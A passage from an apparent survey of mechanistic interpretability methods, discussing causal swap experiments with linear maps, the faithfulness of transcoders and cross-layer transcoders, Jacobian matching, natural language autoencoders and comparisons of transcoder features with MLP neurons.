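But most of these studies only looked for linear structure, so they are weak evidence that no other kind exists. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence of symbols and store it in a clearly non-linear way. The direction of the activations encodes the symbol and their magnitude encodes its position in the sequence, so two symbols at different positions can share a direction. Geiger and colleagues also write that nobody has yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model.

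Sutter and colleagues regard the evidence against linearity as stronger. They cite, among other examples, language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. The circle counts as an exception under some statements of the linearity hypothesis but not others. No single line contains the days in order, but the circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can separate that plane from the rest of the activations. A tester who allows a variable to occupy two directions can therefore use a linear map to swap one day for another.

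Linear maps can also be too flexible. In the experiments on indirect object identification, the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map too had learned part of the task. A linear map can also find the dormant pathway in the lamp example.

### Accuracy, complexity and explanation

A researcher can report how accuracy changes as the map becomes more complex, instead of choosing one kind of map in advance. People who work with probes face the same choice, and have tried limiting what a probe can memorize or measuring how much each increase in complexity improves accuracy. Sutter and colleagues note that none of these approaches settled the question for probes. They find it natural to prefer the linear map because its score follows the language model's progress, but say they can't justify this preference formally.

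As with probes, comparing a trained network with an untrained one is more informative than any single score. In the largest Pythia model, simple maps worked only later in training, so training had made the variable easier to control. The model may not use the variable to produce its ordinary answers, though, because the map could rely on a pathway that is normally inactive.

Geiger and colleagues prefer not to restrict the definition of implementation. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map provides a way to control the network. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should help people predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training.

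The flexibility of the map affects what it means for a network to represent something. On one account, a representation must carry information about some property, the system must use that information, and the representation must be capable of being wrong. The third condition causes trouble for anyone who chooses an algorithm only by how well it fits the network. The lamp counter outputs "dark" for every count above 30, so an algorithm that tracks odd and even counts fits it imperfectly, while one with a special rule for counts above 30 fits it perfectly. Under the second algorithm, the network is working correctly when it outputs "dark" after 31 presses. To say that it has misrepresented an odd count as even, one has to prefer the first algorithm despite its worse fit, perhaps because it is simpler or describes what training was pushing the network towards.

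### Testing on unfamiliar inputs

If an explanation is meant to predict, the natural test of a map is whether it works on inputs that weren't used to find it. The flexible maps pass an easy version of this test. For the task with two pairs of objects, the maps were trained on 1.28 million swaps and tested on 10,000 new ones, so memorizing particular swaps doesn't explain their score of more than 80 percent on a random network.

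In a harder test, Sutter and colleagues trained a map for indirect object identification on one set of names and tested it on different names, and its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than a variable that the language model uses for any name. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalization should have an important role in this kind of research, and note that their theorem doesn't guarantee that a map will generalize.

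Geiger and colleagues explain why a better map should pass such tests. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces, and the proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the second pair matches. If the child really works this way, the same variable should also be useful for arrows that point up or down. A map that depends on features foreign to the system gives little reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a language model's behaviour on changed versions of a task, where some other methods could fail. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might be changed to give the price in a different currency.

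Even success on unfamiliar inputs isn't decisive, because a map that has learned a general way to compare objects could apply it to new ones without help from the network. The harder test therefore still needs an untrained network as a control.

### What doesn't depend on the map

The choice of map does not affect the result when a researcher replaces every activation at some point in the network, because translating the activations, replacing all the coordinates and translating them back gives exactly the activations from the source run. Researchers replaced a whole layer's output in the counting transformers, so no map confined to that output could reveal a running count there that later tokens use.

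The lamp's counter is similar. Its later steps never use the remainder from step 2, so no map of that remainder can make a swap affect step 3. The theorem doesn't apply, because its third assumption requires that, for each output, some setting of the swapped activations produces it. A map that could also change the counter's stored list of presses would avoid this problem. So the conclusion depends on where the tester may intervene, but not on the shape of the map.

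Claims about which variable a set of activations contains depend on the map. For example, "the LSTM keeps a running count" is shorthand for a statement about rotations, because a looser map might fit other algorithms equally well.

The theorem weakens the evidence from the Othello edits less than the evidence from most swap experiments. Nanda and colleagues found the directions to change by training probes to read the board, without using the network's responses to any edit, so the map was not fitted to the moves that should follow. The edits therefore still support the claim that the network uses a representation of the board, relative to directions that a simple probe can find, but they don't support the claim that it represents the rule for updating the board.

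## Interpretability tools that copy outputs by another mechanism

A swap experiment needs a candidate algorithm, and nobody has one for most of what a large language model does. Researchers therefore train a second, more readable network to copy parts of the model, and look for the mechanism in the copy. Here the model is the process being simulated, and the copy is the simulator meant to explain it. If the copy produced the right outputs by a different mechanism, it would explain the model incorrectly.

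### Transcoders and replacement models

The step that follows attention in each transformer layer is an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP's units, its neurons, are hard to interpret because they typically respond to many unrelated things. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore imitated MLPs with transcoders, which have many more units but activate only a few at a time. A transcoder computes

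z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

where x is the MLP's input and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. A feature has an input direction, which determines when it is active, and an output direction, which it adds to the result in proportion to its activation. Training minimizes

‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ‖z‖_1

The first term penalizes differences from the MLP's output, and the second penalizes activity, so that few features are active on any input. Neither term depends on how the MLP computes its output.

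In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 randomly chosen transcoder features. But using a separate transcoder for each layer often produces long chains of nearly identical features, each activating the next. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues shortened these chains with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For one prompt about capital cities, paths from input to output averaged 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

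Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention steps. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their original values, and add a correction for the transcoder's errors. This "local" replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt, but only because of the corrections. The addition pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku were identified using a model of this kind.

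### A transcoder that memorizes what the original computes

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, calls the worry about such copies "mechanistic faithfulness". Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can lack it, in an informal note that he presents as preliminary. The original network has one layer and outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs:

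y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Most training inputs consist of zeros and random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on them learns almost exactly the desired features, one for positive values of each entry and one for negative values.

Olah then makes one data point, p, appear repeatedly. Its first three entries are 1 and the rest are 0. The original network has no special treatment for p, but the transcoder develops a feature that does:

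y += p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The memorizing feature is active on p and outputs p, which is the right answer because the absolute value of 1 is 1. The sparsity penalty favors this feature because it handles p alone, while the same job takes three ordinary features. Olah found that whether such features form depends on the product of how often p recurs and how strongly training penalizes activity. The memorizing feature appeared even when p made up only 5 percent of the data, and the transcoder tilted the input directions of the three ordinary features so that they stayed inactive on p.

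The original network and the copy give the same outputs on p, but a small change to the input makes their outputs differ. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the memorizing feature has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1 on p. Lowering the second input to 0.9 makes the original network output 1, 0.9, 1 in its first three places. The same change lowers the feature's activation to 0.9, so the copy outputs 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. The results differ because each of these outputs depends on all three inputs in the copy but on only one in the original.

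### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

A layer's Jacobian is the table of its derivatives, which give the rate at which each output changes with each input. For the three inputs in the example, the original's Jacobian at p has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the memorizing feature's has 1s everywhere. Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training objective:

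‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Here that difference is 6, one for each wrong entry, so memorizing p now incurs a penalty. Calculating full Jacobians for a large network would take far too much computation. Comparing how the two outputs change along a random direction takes much less, and gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor.

In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the memorizing feature, although the ordinary features for the first three inputs remained slightly tilted. But a transcoder could also correct its Jacobian without changing how it computes its outputs, by using features such as ReLU(x_1 − 0.999). When x_1 is 1, this feature's activation is only 0.001, so it adds almost nothing to the output or the activity penalty, but its derivative is 1. Olah reports that a penalty that depends less on the size of an activation and more on whether the feature is active at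 all helps significantly.

A perfect match to the model's Jacobian may not be desirable. Researchers think that language models spread each feature over several neurons that also help represent other features. If so, changing the input to those neurons has many small side effects that appear in the Jacobian but play no useful part in the computation. A readable copy should leave these out, but nobody can say in advance how much of the Jacobian they account for, so it is unclear how close a match to aim for.

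### Rewriting two steps as one

Olah notes that per-layer transcoders can differ from the original model only to a limited extent, because each has to predict the true activations after a single step. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory contents agree after every step are probably the same program. A cross-layer transcoder loosens this constraint, because a feature that reads the input to the first layer can also supply the output of the tenth.

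*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, illustrates a problem that can arise, using a Boolean network with known workings. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). In the lamp example, a and b are two chances to press one lamp's button, c and d are two chances to press another's, and the output is true if both lamps end up lit. The researchers set the weights by hand so that the first layer computes whether each lamp is lit and the second layer combines the two results.

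The cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, yet none of its second-layer features was ever active. Four of its eight working features each detected one of the four input combinations that light both lamps, and wrote the lamp states and the final answer directly. The other four detected a dark lamp. The transcoder had turned a two-step computation into a lookup table. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network kept both steps.

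Cutting the connection between the two layers stops the original from computing the answer, which shows that it needs both layers. The explanation in the copy includes no such connection.

The training objective favours this rewriting. The penalty for a feature in a cross-layer transcoder is

tanh(c × ‖W‖ × a)

where a is its activation, c is a constant, and W contains all its output vectors for all the layers it writes to. Suppose that c and a are 1 and each output vector has length 1. Two features that each write to one layer cost 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. A single feature that writes to both layers has ‖W‖ = √2 and costs tanh(√2) = 0.89. When both lamps are lit, the original network has three active neurons, one for each lamp and one for the answer, while the shortcut needs only one active feature.

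The table is tiny because there are only 16 possible inputs. Language models have far too many possible inputs for a complete table, so this kind of shortcut should be harder to learn, but a transcoder could still collapse some of the steps.

### The same pattern in language models

The researchers looked for signs of this in real models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained under otherwise similar conditions had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, explanations from a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all of a prediction to features in the first two layers, while those from per-layer transcoders attributed it to features throughout the network.

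These results fit the theory, but they would also appear if the cross-layer transcoder were working as intended, because merging a chain of duplicate features into one early feature also increases activity in the early layers. The two transcoders for Gemma also came from different projects.

In a more telling case, the two tools gave conflicting explanations. The MIT licence, a standard software licence, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty. The per-layer transcoders had features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs in general and work together with others that promote forms of "sell". The cross-layer transcoder seemed to have no equivalent features, and its explanation looked like recall of memorized text. The verb features were active in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 controls.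 Suppressing them in the licence text changed Gemma's prediction to "selling".

So the verb features correspond to something that can affect Gemma's output in the expected way. This doesn't settle which explanation is right, because nobody knows how Gemma completes the licence. It may simply reproduce memorized text, and if so, the per-layer transcoders added a step that Gemma doesn't use.

Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar problem in their own work. Given the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", per-layer transcoders show Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, then the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other through the layers. The cross-layer transcoder doesn't show this back-and-forth. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful if the back-and-forth also happens in the original model.

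### Three kinds of agreement

Claims that a replacement model is faithful can refer to quite different comparisons:

| What researchers compare | How they do it | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| One layer's output | Give the MLP and its transcoder the same original activations | Share of the output's variation that the transcoder misses |
| The whole network's output | Run the network with transcoders in place of its MLPs | How often the most likely token is the same, or the difference between the two sets of probabilities |
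| Response to a perturbation | Push the activations of both networks in the same direction | Similarity of the changes that follow |

Good agreement on one layer doesn't guarantee good agreement on the model's output. In a full replacement model, each transcoder receives activations that earlier transcoders have already distorted, so errors can build up. The best cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model matched the original's most likely token on 50 percent of prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the result comes from a small model and short texts like those in training, and that tests under distribution shift are still inadequate.

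Other replacements score much higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter language model matched the model's most likely token 98.7 percent of the time on the study's own prompts. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator and got pictures that were qualitatively the same but not identical. The percentages depend heavily on the prompts, so comparing them doesn't show which replacement is better.

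The 98.7 percent figure in the study of agent memory doesn't rule out poor transcoders as the reason the study didn't find a certain circuit in the small model, although the study interprets it that way. In the Boolean network, the copy reproduced every output but still lacked a step that the original needed.

Perturbations test the mechanism more directly. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same direction, the changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably in later layers, especially in the size of the changes. The two models had matched exactly before the perturbation, but that match was no evidence that they would respond to it in the same way.

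### Checking the explanation on the original network

The best defence of replacement models is that researchers use them to form hypotheses, then test the hypotheses on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues ranked how strongly features influence one another, both by the replacement model's predictions and by the effects of removing features from the original. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, replacing the feature for Texas with one for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

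Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept this as the best available standard but argue that it only reduces the problem. Drawing on other work by Šekrst, they object that matching outputs is only a behavioural criterion and has the usual limits of such tests. They compare a replacement model to a model organism in biology, where researchers study a convenient substitute and infer that the original is similar. The Dallas test is partly independent of the substitute because Claude itself produces "Sacramento", and a misleading substitute would tend to predict effects that don't occur. But the features that researchers manipulate still belong to the transcoder.

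This seems right, and it matters most for steps that the transcoder leaves out. An intervention can refute a connection in an explanation, but nobody thinks to test a step that the explanation omits. Even a successful test doesn't single out one explanation, since several algorithms can fit the same network.

Šekrst and Geld mainly criticize a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder. One network describes a model's activations in English, and a second network tries to recover the activations from the description. Training rewards accurate recovery, and the published versions recover about 60 to 80 percent of the variation. But if the first network learned to write "Tuesday" whenever the lamp was lit, and the second learned to decode it, they would recover the activations perfectly from a false description. In practice, the first network starts from ordinary summaries of the text, and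 training penalizes it for straying far from that style, which keeps the descriptions readable but doesn't make them true.

### Comparing features with the network's own neurons

Researchers can compare features with the neurons of the original MLP instead of checking features one by one. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 openly available per-layer transcoders and found many features whose input and output directions closely matched those of a single neuron. In late layers, these "neuron features" accounted for over half of all feature activity.

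They also built an alternative to the transcoders that replaces the MLP by keeping only the most active neurons for each token and applying a trained linear correction to their combined output. It reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than the transcoders did, but it kept the whole network's predictions closer to those of the original network. Part of what transcoders learn therefore improves the match to a layer's output without mattering to the network's behaviour.

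To compare derivatives, they measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, it was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, just as high for the neuron features alone, and only about 0.05 for the remaining features. We should expect some mismatch if Olah is right about side effects in the Jacobian, but that wouldn't explain why nearly all the agreement comes from the neuron features.

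The remaining features also depended more on the random starting point. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders from different starting points, each with about a million features, and only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other. That is close to the layer's neuron count, which is 20,480 if positive and negative activations count separately. In a preliminary look at cross-layer transcoders, the features that relied most on writing to later layers tended to resemble neurons least.

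The other features may still be useful to a reader. For 76 percent of the two-word phrases tested, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to text containing that phrase, while almost no neuron did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original network represents such phrases separately. They tested only derivatives, so they also don't know how the features would compare under larger interventions.

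Neurons are a questionable standard in an ordinary network because they respond to so many unrelated things. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoid this problem by training a small language model on children's stories and allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at once. The model's neurons are much easier to interpret, and each MLP output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors. They then trained a transcoder with as many features as the MLP has neurons and the same limit of eight active at once, so it could in principle have recovered the MLP exactly.

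The transcoder reproduced the layer's output with a normalized error of only 0.01. But the average cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and the closest one in the transcoder was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. Random vectors would give about 0.24, and a sparse autoencoder, a related tool that reconstructs the layer's output from that output alone, gave 0.465. Training on the layer's input as well as its output seems to bring the copy closer to the real mechanism.

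However, the average counts every neuron equally, while the output error depends mostly on neurons that are often active. The transcoder may have recovered those neurons well and the rarely active ones badly. If so, its explanations would be least reliable for unusual inputs, where the low average error is weak evidence of how well it works.
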